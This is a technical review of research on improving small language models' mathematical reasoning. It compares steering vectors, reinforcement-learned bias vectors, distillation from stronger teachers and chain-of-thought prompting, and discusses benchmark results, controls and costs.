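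In *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*, Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) compared a model's hidden states on examples it had solved with its hidden states on examples it got wrong, or on strings of 75 random characters. For most results they used the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which the differences vary most. They added it at the middle layer of two Pythia models (1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters) and of Mistral 7B.

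The Pythia models improved slightly on the easiest task, which was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave the groceries to". Mistral improved on GSM8K and on a deduction task (mice are afraid of wolves, Gertrude is a mouse, what is Gertrude afraid of?). Højer and colleagues plot these results instead of tabulating them, and the GSM8K curve is jagged. They tried strengths from −3 to 3 for Mistral and had no separate set of questions for choosing among them, so some of the gain may come from picking the best point on a noisy curve. They also did not test a random vector of the same size, which would have shown how much of the gain came from that choice.

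One of their examples is a problem about how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white. Unsteered, Mistral computed 2 + 1/2 = 2.5. Steered at a strength of −2.6, it wrote the same text up to the amount of white fibre, then added "which is 1 bolt of white fiber" and got 3. In another example, the unsteered model correctly reduced 180 downloads by 30% to 126, but at a strength of 3 it wrote 120. Steering seems to have moved the model between continuations that were both already likely, and it could introduce an error into a correct solution as well as correct a wrong one.

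Højer and colleagues also found that the vector from the deduction task raised GSM8K accuracy about as much as the vector from GSM8K itself. The deduction vector was made from facts about mice and wolves, which can hardly supply arithmetic ability, so if the gain is real, Mistral already had that ability.

Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, ran better controls. They told three models to answer maths questions directly, sorted the questions by whether the answer was right, and calculated the average difference in each attention head's output at the last prompt token. They then steered only the eight heads with the highest scores on

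$$s = \left\langle W_U^\top (p_+ - p_-),\ \delta \right\rangle$$

Here $p_+$ and $p_-$ give the frequency of each possible first token among right and wrong answers, $W_U$ is the matrix that converts a hidden state into token scores, and $\delta$ is what steering the head adds to the hidden state. A high score for a head means that steering it favours openings that are common among right answers.

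Steering raised accuracy on GSM8K from 66.8% to 83.7% for an eight-billion-parameter Llama, from 76.2% to 89.8% for a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 and from 49.4% to 88.0% for a twelve-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The controls used Llama on MATH-500, a 500-question subset of MATH. Steering raised accuracy there from 40.8% to 45.0%, while steering randomly chosen heads gave 41.1% and using random directions gave 39.7%. Reversing the vector on GSM8K lowered Llama's accuracy from 65.0% to 46.8%.

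The steered models wrote short derivations even though the researchers supplied no reasoning text. This may be because the contrast between right and wrong answers was largely a contrast between answers with and without working, which is what a teacher's solutions normally provide. Right answers tended to begin with "To", as in "To find the total", and wrong ones with a dollar sign. Llama's supposedly direct answers to GSM8K also averaged 93 tokens, so some must have included working.

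The gains were measured against baseline prompts that discouraged reasoning, and Qwen3's prompt explicitly told it not to show any working. Steering mostly restored accuracy lost to that instruction. In that sense it did release reasoning the model already had, but the same models might gain much less over an ordinary prompt.

### Vectors trained by reinforcement learning

An averaged steering vector may miss the most useful direction, so a trained vector is a stronger test of how much reasoning adding a fixed vector can release. The vector can be trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. This needs correct answers but no solutions from a teacher.

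In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one vector per layer in this way and froze all the original weights. An eight-billion-parameter Llama then has 131,072 trainable numbers, or one for about every 61,000 weights. They also trained the same models with all weights adjustable. The table shows accuracy in per cent when training and test questions came from the same benchmark.

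| Model | Benchmark | Before training | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 1.1 | 70.4 | 76.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH | 0.8 | 22.1 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 66.0 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
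| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MATH | 32.5 | 50.8 | 52.4 |

The vectors matched or beat full training in two of the eight cases and fell 1.6 to 6.6 points short in the others. Sinii and colleagues also tested each model on the benchmark it had not trained on, and the average shortfall over all 16 combinations was about 1.5 points. That is remarkable for so few trained parameters, though "matches full training" is a little generous. Full training is also not an upper limit here. It scored seven points below the vectors for Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH, despite having far more parameters to adjust, and Sinii and colleagues say they tried only a narrow range of training settings.

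Much of the rise in scores from around 1% to above 70% comes from formatting, not a new skill. An answer counted only if the model put it inside a LaTeX box command, which base models seldom do unprompted. Venhoff and colleagues, whose study is described below, used a different prompt and grading method, and the same Llama-3.1-8B base model scored 37.8% on GSM8K. About half of its 69-point gain may therefore come from learning to present the answer correctly.

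Sinii and colleagues conclude that the pretrained models already had the reasoning skills. This conclusion depends on what they call a working assumption, that a vector can amplify features the network has but cannot create new ones. The accuracy figures therefore can't support the assumption.

Steering can change what a network computes without changing its weights. For example, a neuron might output $\max(0, x-3)$, where $x$ is some quantity the network computes from the hidden state. As long as $x$ stays between 0 and 3, the output is zero. If a vector raises $x$ by 3, the neuron outputs the original $x$, and later layers can use it. This could be called releasing an existing ability, because the weights that compute $x$ have not changed, but the network as a whole now computes something it did not compute before. When training tunes 131,072 such shifts on about 9,000 to 12,000 problems,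 it becomes hard to distinguish releasing an ability from assembling one.

The most striking evidence for the release view comes from a follow-up study. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained a vector at one layer at a time and tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. A vector at the last layer can only change the scores for the next token, because no later layer processes it. In the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math, this vector raised average accuracy from 14.3% to 29.4%, about half the gain from full training, which reached 43.8%. It mainly made "To" more likely as the first token. Without the vector, adding "To" to the end of the prompt raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain.

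A model seems unlikely to learn mathematics from the word "To". In an eight-billion-parameter Llama, the corresponding word was "Step", and the effect was weaker.

These scores come from sampling, which lowers the baseline. Without any training, switching to greedy decoding raised Qwen's accuracy from 14.3% to 24.8% and Llama's from 11.7% to 21.5%. Full training raised Llama's accuracy with sampling to 26.4%, so greedy decoding alone achieved two thirds of that gain.

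However, an opening word does not explain the whole effect. The best single vector in Qwen's middle layers reached about 40%, and vectors at all layers together reached 42.9%. The middle-layer vectors might do more than start a derivation, but Sinii and colleagues could not trace their effect to a specific mechanism.

### Base models steered by a reasoning model

A *reasoning model* is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make the boldest claim for the release view in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They argue that pretraining already gives a base model the individual reasoning operations, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, and that training it into a reasoning model mainly teaches it when to use them.

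To test this, they collected 430,122 sentences from reasoning models' solutions to MMLU-Pro questions. They grouped the sentences by their activations, which gave 10 to 20 categories of reasoning step. For each category, they trained a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model had. They also trained one general vector on randomly chosen stretches of reasoning.

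The base model then solved new problems while the reasoning model processed the same text. At each token, the reasoning model's activations determined which category was due, and the researchers added the matching vector to the base model at several strengths. They kept whichever resulting token the reasoning model found most probable. They measured success as the share of the gap that steering closed:

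$$\text{share} = \frac{\text{steered} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning model} - \text{base}}$$

The table gives their results on MATH-500. Four of the pairs use models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, and the fifth uses QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Base | Steered | Reasoning model's score | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
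| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | distilled from R1 | 66.2 | 68.4 | 78.6 | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | distilled from R1 | 27.8 | 29.6 | 79.8 | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | distilled from R1 | 59.1 | 74.6 | 85.7 | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | distilled from R1 | 59.4 | 74.6 | 86.0 | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | 63.4 | 84.4 | 86.4 | 91% |

For small students, the other rows of results matter more than the 91% that Venhoff and colleagues report in their abstract. On competition mathematics, the two smallest base models recovered only 18% and 3.5% of the gap to their distilled versions. On GSM8K, steering raised the same Llama from 37.8% to 63.4%, closing 56% of the gap. So steering brought out much of the grade-school arithmetic that its distilled version can do, but almost none of the competition mathematics. The smallest Qwen had no gap to close on GSM8K, where it scored 83.8% and its distilled counterpart 80.8%.

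The type of training may also matter. With the same 32-billion-parameter base model, steering recovered 91% of the gain from reinforcement learning and 57% of the gain from distillation. This would make sense if reinforcement learning mostly strengthens what a model already does occasionally, while distillation also adds material from another model. But a single comparison is weak evidence, especially since the base model's own score differs by four points between the two rows.

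Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on the QwQ pair. The general vector alone reached 76.8%. Adding the category vectors at random moments gave 77.8%, and replacing them with random vectors gave 77.2%. So about 13 of the 21 points that steering gained came from one general vector with no timing. The claim about learning *when* to reason depends on the remaining seven or eight points. The controls support the simpler claim that a vector can release reasoning, because one fixed vector closed more than half the gap.

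They also argue that 15 vectors contain far too little information to encode the answers to hundreds of problems. That is true, but the reasoning model's choices of vector add information. If steering affects 12% of a 500-token solution, its 60 choices among 15 vectors can supply as much as 230 bits, enough for a short hint. The reasoning model also chooses between steering strengths by evaluating the resulting tokens. The control with random vectors suggests that choosing between strengths helped little, unless the random vectors were too weak to produce different tokens to choose from.

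*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) replaces some of the base model's tokens with a reasoning model's instead of using vectors. With Qwen3 models, replacing the roughly 4% of tokens where the two models disagreed most worked better than replacing a random 25% or the first 25%. According to the paper's plain-language summary, about 8% of the words account for most of the gap between the two models, and they tend to come early, when the model is deciding how to approach the problem.

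The study also tested Llama-3.1-8B with its R1-distilled version, the pair for which steering closed only 3.5% of the gap on MATH-500. Replacing about 20% of the tokens closed about 91% of the gap in how often at least one of eight attempts was correct. The two measures are different, but the contrast is large. The base Llama can write most of a solution if another model supplies the decisive words, and Venhoff and colleagues' vectors did not replace those words well.

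This means that reasoning models add more than the slogan "base models know how, reasoning models know when" seems to imply. Choosing what to do next is a large part of solving a hard problem. A model that can carry out a plan but can't come up with one lacks an important ability, and these results suggest that a few vectors don't give the weaker base models that ability.

### What recovered accuracy can establish

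When a frozen model solves a problem with a steering vector, its weights are sufficient for that problem given the vector. These successes set a lower bound on what the model can solve with steering, but not an upper bound, because a vector researchers haven't tried might work on the problems that remain unsolved.

Venhoff and colleagues' steering brought the Llama-3.1-8B base model to 29.6% on MATH-500. With reinforcement learning on MATH, Sinii and colleagues reached 22.1% by training vectors and 27.4% by training all the weights. The version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8%. The model thus made little progress on hard mathematics by learning from its own attempts, even when every weight could change, and improved far more by learning from a strong teacher's solutions. The comparison is rough because the amount of training, the prompts and the permitted length of answers all differed.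 Still, the simplest reading is that the model learned something from the teacher's text that it did not find by itself.

No experiment could count against the release view if its defenders treat every improvement as release, for example by replying that distillation also released a latent ability, only more thoroughly than any vector has. Testing the view requires a measure of what the student can do that doesn't depend on steering. One candidate is whether the unsteered student solves a problem at least once in, say, 100 attempts. If steering only releases existing reasoning, it should make the student more reliable on the problems it sometimes solves and leave the others unsolved. The steering studies above compare average accuracy, which can't separate these two groups of problems.

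### Models with little to release

The view makes a clearer prediction about models too weak to reason at all. A vector might make them write longer answers in the right form, but their accuracy should not change. Højer and colleagues assumed this rather than testing it. They left the Pythia models out of the deduction task and GSM8K because the models could not do these tasks adequately, and they argued that a vector made from a model's own hidden states could not be expected to help there.

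Belitsky and colleagues did steer very small students. The table averages their results over ARC-Challenge, GSM8K, CommonsenseQA and PIQA, with changes in percentage points.

| Student | Parameters | Change, greedy | Change, sampling | Tokens per answer, unsteered to steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 0.36 billion | +1.6 | +1.0 | 74 to 294 |
| Qwen2 | 0.5 billion | +0.6 | −1.0 | 100 to 225 |
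| Llama-3.2 | 1 billion | +0.6 | −0.5 | 122 to 291 |
| Llama-3.2 | 3 billion | +2.4 | +1.6 | 160 to 285 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.8 billion | +1.3 | +1.2 | 108 to 329 |
| Llama-3.1 | 8 billion | +1.5 | +1.6 | 156 to 297 |

Steering made every student's answers about two to four times as long. With sampling, accuracy rose by 1.2 to 1.6 points for the three largest students but fell for two of the three smallest.

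SmolLM2's results are what the release view predicts, though they look like an exception before one compares them with guessing. With steering and sampling, it scored close to chance on ARC-Challenge (24.5%), CommonsenseQA (21.3%) and PIQA (50.7%). Its largest gain in this mode was on PIQA, where it had scored 48.1% without steering, just below chance. GSM8K is a better test because guessing doesn't help there. Steering took SmolLM2 from 8.5% to 9.0% with greedy decoding, about six more correct answers out of 1,319, and from 8.1% to 7.9% with sampling. The steered model wrote about four times as much text per answer across the benchmarks but solved practically no more arithmetic problems.

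Even the format of the answer seems to depend on what the student has already learned. Belitsky and colleagues easily steered SmolLM2 to number its steps, but it rarely adopted a format with premises in square brackets. They suspect that its training text contained few examples of that format.

A steering vector that fails is weaker evidence about a model's reasoning ability than one that succeeds. Cache steering barely raised the half-billion-parameter Qwen2's accuracy on GSM8K, but activation steering raised it by more than six points and a step-by-step prompt raised it by seven and a half. The model therefore already had some ability that the cache vector failed to release.

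A model's size is also a poor guide to how much reasoning steering can release. Pythia-2.8B performed inadequately on GSM8K, whereas Qwen2.5-1.5B, about half as large, reached 73.8% with trained steering vectors and unchanged weights. Pythia dates from early 2023 and Qwen2.5 from late 2024, and developers changed pretraining a great deal in between. If steering only releases reasoning a small model already has, the model's pretraining should matter more than its parameter count.

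## The view that training or a prompt is the better way

Training and prompting are older alternatives to steering. People who prefer training tend to think small models lack some of the reasoning they need, while people who prefer prompting tend to think a short instruction is enough to bring out reasoning the models already have.

### What training on worked solutions changes

In supervised distillation, the student learns to predict each token of the teacher's solution from the question and the tokens before it. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, derive the training loss from a broader aim, which is to make the student as likely as the teacher to write any given solution. For a question $x$, the distance between the two models is

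$$D_{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S) = \sum_{y} p_T(y\mid x)\left[\log p_T(y\mid x) - \log p_S(y\mid x)\right]$$

where $y$ runs over all possible solutions, and $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each. The first term in the brackets does not depend on the student, so training can ignore it. The sum has far too many terms to compute, so one solution $\hat{y}$ sampled from the teacher stands in for all of them. That leaves

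$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t \log p_S(\hat{y}_t \mid x, \hat{y}_{<t})$$

Suppose the teacher wrote "23 − 20 = 3" and the student gives the final 3 a probability of 0.5. That token adds 0.69 to the loss. Training adjusts the weights to make the token more likely, and at a probability of 0.9 it adds only 0.11. The loss treats a "Wait" the same as the result of a calculation, so a student can lower its loss by learning the teacher's style, its mathematics or both.

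Changing weights can shift a model's score by different amounts on different inputs, which adding a fixed vector can't do directly. In a toy example, the student subtracts when the score $w \cdot h$ is positive and adds when it is negative. The hidden state $h$ is (1, 0) in problems where someone uses things up and (0, 1) in problems where someone buys more. With $w = (1, 1)$, the score is 1 in both cases, so the student always subtracts. A steering vector $s$ changes the score to $w \cdot h + w \cdot s$, which shifts both cases by the same amount, so the student still does the same thing in both. Changing $w$ to (1, −1) gives scores of 1 and −1, so the student gets both right. LoRA can also shift the two cases differently, because it adds $BAh$ to a layer's output, where $A$ and $B$ are the small trained matrices, and $BAh$ depends on $h$.

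A steering vector can partly get around this limit, because shifting activations can also change which neurons in later layers become active. But it still depends on distinctions already encoded somewhere in the student's weights, while training can create a distinction where the student needs it.

### From T5 to the small models of 2026

Magister, Mallinson and colleagues fine-tuned T5 XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, on chains of thought from much larger models (*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, 2022). Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 8.1% to 22.0% with solutions from the 540-billion-parameter PaLM, and to 18.4% with solutions from GPT-3. Ho and colleagues trained smaller models on a larger model's reasoning around the same time, and Hsieh and colleagues (2023) used a large model's outputs to train small ones for specific tasks. These early scores were low. The one-billion-parameter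 Llama released in 2024 solves about twice as many GSM8K problems as the distilled T5, without a special prompt.

Distillation became the standard way to make small reasoning models after DeepSeek-AI (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025) fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples generated with its large reasoning model. DeepSeek-AI used no reinforcement learning on the six models. The smallest has 1.5 billion parameters, and the table compares its scores, in per cent, with those of GPT-4o, the model that supplied the worked solutions for cache steering.

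| Benchmark | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.9 | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 83.9 | 74.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 33.8 | 49.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 16.9 | 32.9 |

The student beat GPT-4o on mathematics but did much worse on science and programming. Part of its mathematical skill came from its base model, a maths-specialised Qwen that scored about 66% on MATH-500 in the tests by Venhoff and colleagues.

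The 32-billion-parameter student is a cleaner test of what the teacher's text adds, because DeepSeek-AI also trained a Qwen base model of that size with reinforcement learning alone, for more than 10,000 steps. That model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model reached 72.6%. With smaller models, early attempts at reinforcement learning alone brought no meaningful gains on AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A later attempt with a maths-specialised seven-billion-parameter model worked, but it reached only 22.3%, compared with 55.5% for the distilled model of the same size.

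*Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports the share of AIME 2025 problems that a model solves at least once in eight attempts, which is a better test of new skills than average accuracy. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 27.9%. Three versions trained with reinforcement learning on 8,000 to 57,000 problems scored 28.1% to 53.4%. A version trained on 920 solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.7%.

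The distilled model therefore solved many problems that the base model had failed eight times in a row. This looks like new skill, but training may instead have released an ability the base model already had. 920 solutions is very little text from which to learn competition mathematics, and the base model might have solved some of these problems if given more than eight attempts.

Small student models seem to need much more training text than large ones. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares Qwen2.5 models trained on s1K, a curated set of 1,000 long solutions, with DeepSeek's distilled models of the same sizes. On MATH, the s1K model scored 87.0% and DeepSeek's 91.4% at 32 billion parameters, but the scores were 42.6% and 81.8% at 1.5 billion. Some of the gap at the smaller size comes from the starting point, because DeepSeek's smallest model was built from a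 specialised maths model and the s1K model was not. Still, if a thousand examples are enough to bring out a large model's reasoning but far too few for a small one, the small model probably has less reasoning ability to bring out.

In the most detailed recent case, Yan and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 on 448,000 solutions, most of them written entirely by gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. Its accuracy rose from 47.4% to 83.3% on AIME 2025 and from 35.1% to 67.5% on a recent set of LiveCodeBench problems, but only from 62.5% to 68.4% on GPQA Diamond. The AIME figures average 64 attempts at each of 30 problems, so luck in sampling explains little of the gain. No steering result on a model of this size comes close to this 36-point gain on competition mathematics.

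*VibeThinker-3B* (2026) reports that a model with three billion parameters scored in the same range as Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, two of the strongest models of late 2025, on mathematics and programming contests. This is evidence about training in general, not distillation specifically. Its developers suggest that reasoning with checkable answers compresses well into few parameters, while broad knowledge needs a large model. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that the model falls well behind its larger competitors on GPQA Diamond. DeepSeek's smallest student has the same weakness, and a steering vector seems even less likely than training to supply missing facts.

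### Teachers that are too strong

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, found that very strong teachers may not suit small students. They fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 MATH problems and varied which model wrote the solutions. One comparison was between a reasoning model, which wrote long solutions with doubts and corrections, and an ordinary model of the same size, which wrote short ones. Another was between ordinary Qwen models with 72 and 3 billion parameters. The table gives the average accuracy of seven of the students on five mathematics benchmarks.

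| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

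All five students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short solutions, and both larger ones did better with long ones. The evidence on teacher size is weaker because several of the differences are only about 0.7 points, which is how much one AIME problem moves the average. The five benchmarks count equally in that average, although two of them have only 30 and 40 problems.

Mixing long and short solutions worked better than using either alone. With one long solution for every four short ones, the three-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 45.9%.

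DeepSeek's smallest model, by contrast, learned successfully from long solutions by a very strong teacher, but it had about a hundred times as many examples and a maths-specialised base. Li, Yue and colleagues also found a much smaller penalty for long solutions in a maths-specialised student than in a general one of the same size, and they suspect that a lack of knowledge in the subject is part of the problem. The gap may therefore be due to little data and a weak starting point rather than a fixed limit on small models.

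Yan and colleagues point to a difficulty in the method itself, which is that the student always continues the teacher's text during training but has to continue its own, mistakes included, when it answers a question. They had a trained student answer 50,000 of its training questions again and stopped each answer at 1.5 times the length of the teacher's solution. About 15,000 answers were still unfinished. They cut these at a random point in the second half, had the teacher complete them, and trained the student on the result. This extra round added between 0.3 and 0.9 points on each benchmark in the final model, so it may have solved only a small part of the problem.

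The loss can also move the student's probabilities in the wrong direction. If the teacher gives a word a probability of 30% and the student gives it 70%, the student should use it less. But training makes the word more likely whenever it appears in a sampled solution. Many samples per question would correct this, because most of them would have other words in its place, but training sets often have just one. Yan and colleagues therefore favoured solutions in which the teacher was confident and the student was not. With 50,000 maths solutions, this raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 76.1% to 79.2%.

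### Learning the manner without the substance

An older objection is that imitation mostly teaches style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens, mainly public ChatGPT conversations. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and academic questions, the models did no better than before training, and more conversations did not help. One model explained the difference between two learning algorithms with ChatGPT's typical overview, list and summary, but the explanation was completely wrong.

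They also found an exception when they trained a model on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to one type of factual question. Its accuracy on such questions rose sharply and came close to ChatGPT's. They concluded that imitation can transfer a narrow skill but would need an enormous dataset to transfer everything a large model can do.

The distilled reasoning models partly answer this objection. Mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a confident tone can't account for a rise from 47% to 83%. But these models also fit the exception, because their training sets are large and concentrate on the kinds of problems where they improve most. They gain less on questions that depend on broad knowledge.

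At the smallest sizes, the objection still has force. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, trained three students of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters with LoRA. They made a series of teachers by blending the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers briefly:

$$\theta_T(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_R + \lambda\,\theta_I$$

At $\lambda = 0$ the teacher is the reasoning model $\theta_R$, and at $\lambda = 1$ it is the brief model $\theta_I$. With three pairs of models and six values of $\lambda$, there were 54 combinations of student and teacher. The students closely copied their teachers' habits, including the use of words such as "wait" and "recheck". Yet in 41 of the 54 combinations, the student scored lower on MATH-500 than it had before training.

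Even the briefest teachers lowered the scores in six of nine cases, so length was not the only problem. The training sets had only 1,015 to 2,261 problems, all of which the brief teacher could solve, so the students may have had little to learn from them.

Kim and colleagues then looked for the copied manner in the weights. The LoRA update had 16 directions in each layer it modified, and students trained on reasoning teachers shared roughly five to eight of them. Removing the shared directions cut the number of words like "wait" to 0.2–10% of its earlier level and left short, complete solutions. A reasoning model's manner therefore takes up a small part of even a small update, which makes it a plausible target for a steering vector. But no such edit raised a student's average accuracy above that of the untrained model.

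### Structure and content in the teacher's solutions

In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested which parts of a solution the student needs. They damaged 4,618 long solutions in different ways and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen on each version. The table shows the model's average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks for each version.

| Training data | Average accuracy |
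|---|---|
| None | 56.7 |
| Correct solutions | 66.3 |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1 |
| All phrases like "wait" and "but" removed | 63.0 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 |
| All digits random | 2.7 |
| All steps in random order | 56.1 |
| Two thirds of steps deleted | 53.5 |
| All steps replaced by steps from other solutions | 44.5 |

Li, Cao and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps matters little. The evidence on structure is strong. After training on solutions with two thirds of the steps deleted, the model wrote nine times as much text as before and used 45 times as many reasoning phrases, but solved fewer problems. When trained on shuffled steps, it began over 92% of its answers with a word like "Alternatively" or "Wait", before there was anything to reconsider.

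The claim about content goes too far, since students apparently tolerate a lot of noise in the content but still need some of it to be right. When 70% of digits are replaced at random, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the rest by chance), while each wrong digit appears only 7% of the time. The right digit is still the best guess, so the student can go on calculating correctly. When every digit is random, that signal disappears and accuracy falls to 2.7%.

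The experiments used a much larger student than most steering studies do. Li, Cao and colleagues trained eight models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on 17,000 undamaged solutions, and seven improved noticeably. Llama-3.1-8B gained very little on a set of olympiad problems, and it solved under 10% of them even with eight attempts. Other models gained most where repeated attempts already helped, which suggests that distillation on this scale depends heavily on what the student can already do.

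### Prompts and small models

In 2022, prompting seemed to offer small models little benefit. Wei and colleagues found that few-shot prompts with reasoning made these models perform worse, and Magister and colleagues started from the premise that such reasoning appears only in models with at least tens of billions of parameters. The same year, Kojima and colleagues showed that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could replace the examples.

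*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on GSM8K and MATH with instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box command. Some prompts also included worked examples, usually eight.

On GSM8K, the instruction alone did better than the instruction with examples when the researchers graded the number in the box. The examples had seemed to help at first because popular grading software took the last number in the text as the answer. If a model added a remark containing another number after its boxed answer, the software graded the wrong number. The examples had mainly taught models to end in the form that the software expected.

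The result was the same for most small models, including Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, which did best without examples. But examples significantly improved the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B and two older seven-billion-parameter models. Examples therefore helped weaker models rather than stronger ones, the reverse of the pattern in 2022. Cheng, Pan and colleagues suggest that examples supply intermediate steps that weaker models struggle to produce themselves.

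Better examples, with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, a large Qwen model, helped students with at least 7 billion parameters slightly more than standard examples did, but seldom more than the instruction alone. Replacing half of the words in the examples with "XXX" usually caused no significant drop in performance, so the models seem to have largely ignored the examples. This weakens the case for cache steering on mathematics, because it builds vectors from few-shot prompts to replace examples that most of these models gain little from.

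Examples can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes how reasoning models copy steps from an example that shares many words with the question. In one case, an example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of around 18, and the model copied this step when answering a question about divisibility by 22. The step was still relevant, because a number that uses each of these digits once is divisible by 11 only if the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each sum to 18. But the model did not account for the last digit also having to be even.

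The case for prompts over steering is therefore mostly a case for the bare instruction. The gain that Sinii and colleagues got from the single word "To" also supports this. However, the prompts of Cheng, Pan and colleagues all contained the instruction, so their results do not show how much it adds to a plain question. It may add very little for an instruction-tuned model that explains its answers anyway. The models they tested also date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer small models, such as the "thinking" versions of Qwen3, write long chains of thought without any instruction.

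### What each method costs

The methods differ in what they require before the student can answer its first question. The figures for prompt length are rough.

| Method | Data | Training | Added to each prompt | Access to the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt | None | None | About 10 tokens | Text only |
| Few-shot prompt | A few worked examples | None | About 1,000 tokens for eight examples | Text only |
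| Cache steering | 100 to 400 contrastive pairs, and labelled questions for tuning | None, but a search for good settings | One token | Reading and editing the cache |
| Trained vectors | Thousands of problems with known answers | Reinforcement learning with frozen weights | None | Hidden states and gradients |
| Supervised distillation | About 1,000 to 800,000 worked solutions | Fine-tuning of all weights or with LoRA | None | Weights |

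Distillation takes the most work to set up. DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning on competition problems from 2024, and 17,000 solutions of that length come to about 150 million tokens, before any training. Yan and colleagues then trained for six rounds on texts of up to 64,000 tokens. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for training, and with 17,000 solutions Li, Cao and colleagues found that it worked about as well as changing all the weights. The teacher only has to supply text, so it can be a model that people can use but not download. Some newer methods instead train the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which requires access to those probabilities and is difficult if the two models split text into tokens differently.

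Distilled students also take a lot of compute to run because they write so much. After training on long solutions, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen wrote 3,972 tokens per MATH-500 problem instead of 684, and 15,902 per AIME problem instead of 825. Steered students write about 300 tokens per answer. Training can also weaken other abilities. The same Qwen's score on grade-school maths in several languages fell from 42.3% to 33.7% after full fine-tuning on 17,000 DeepSeek-R1 solutions, although it followed instructions almost as well as before. Prompts and vectors are easy to leave out when a question doesn't need them, and so is a LoRA update if the user stores it separately.

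Few-shot prompts take up memory that cache steering does not need. In the one-billion-parameter Llama, each token's keys and values are 16,384 numbers, or 32 KiB at two bytes each, so 1,000 tokens of examples need about 31 MiB. But if the examples are the same for every question, a server can process them once and reuse the stored keys and values, so cache steering saves only a modest amount of computing time.

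Many users don't need to distill a model themselves, because DeepSeek-AI and Yan and colleagues have both published the weights of their student models, and anyone who wants a small model that reasons can download one. Steering's easy set-up matters mainly to people who have to keep a particular model, or who want a way of reasoning that no published model offers.

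## Steering compared with fine-tuning

Belitsky and colleagues present cache steering as an alternative to fine-tuning and a way to distill a teacher's reasoning style. They compared steered students with unsteered ones, with a step-by-step prompt and with activation steering, but they did not fine-tune any student, so they did not test cache steering against ordinary distillation. They could have done so without new data by using LoRA to train a student on the GPT-4o solutions from which they built the vectors.

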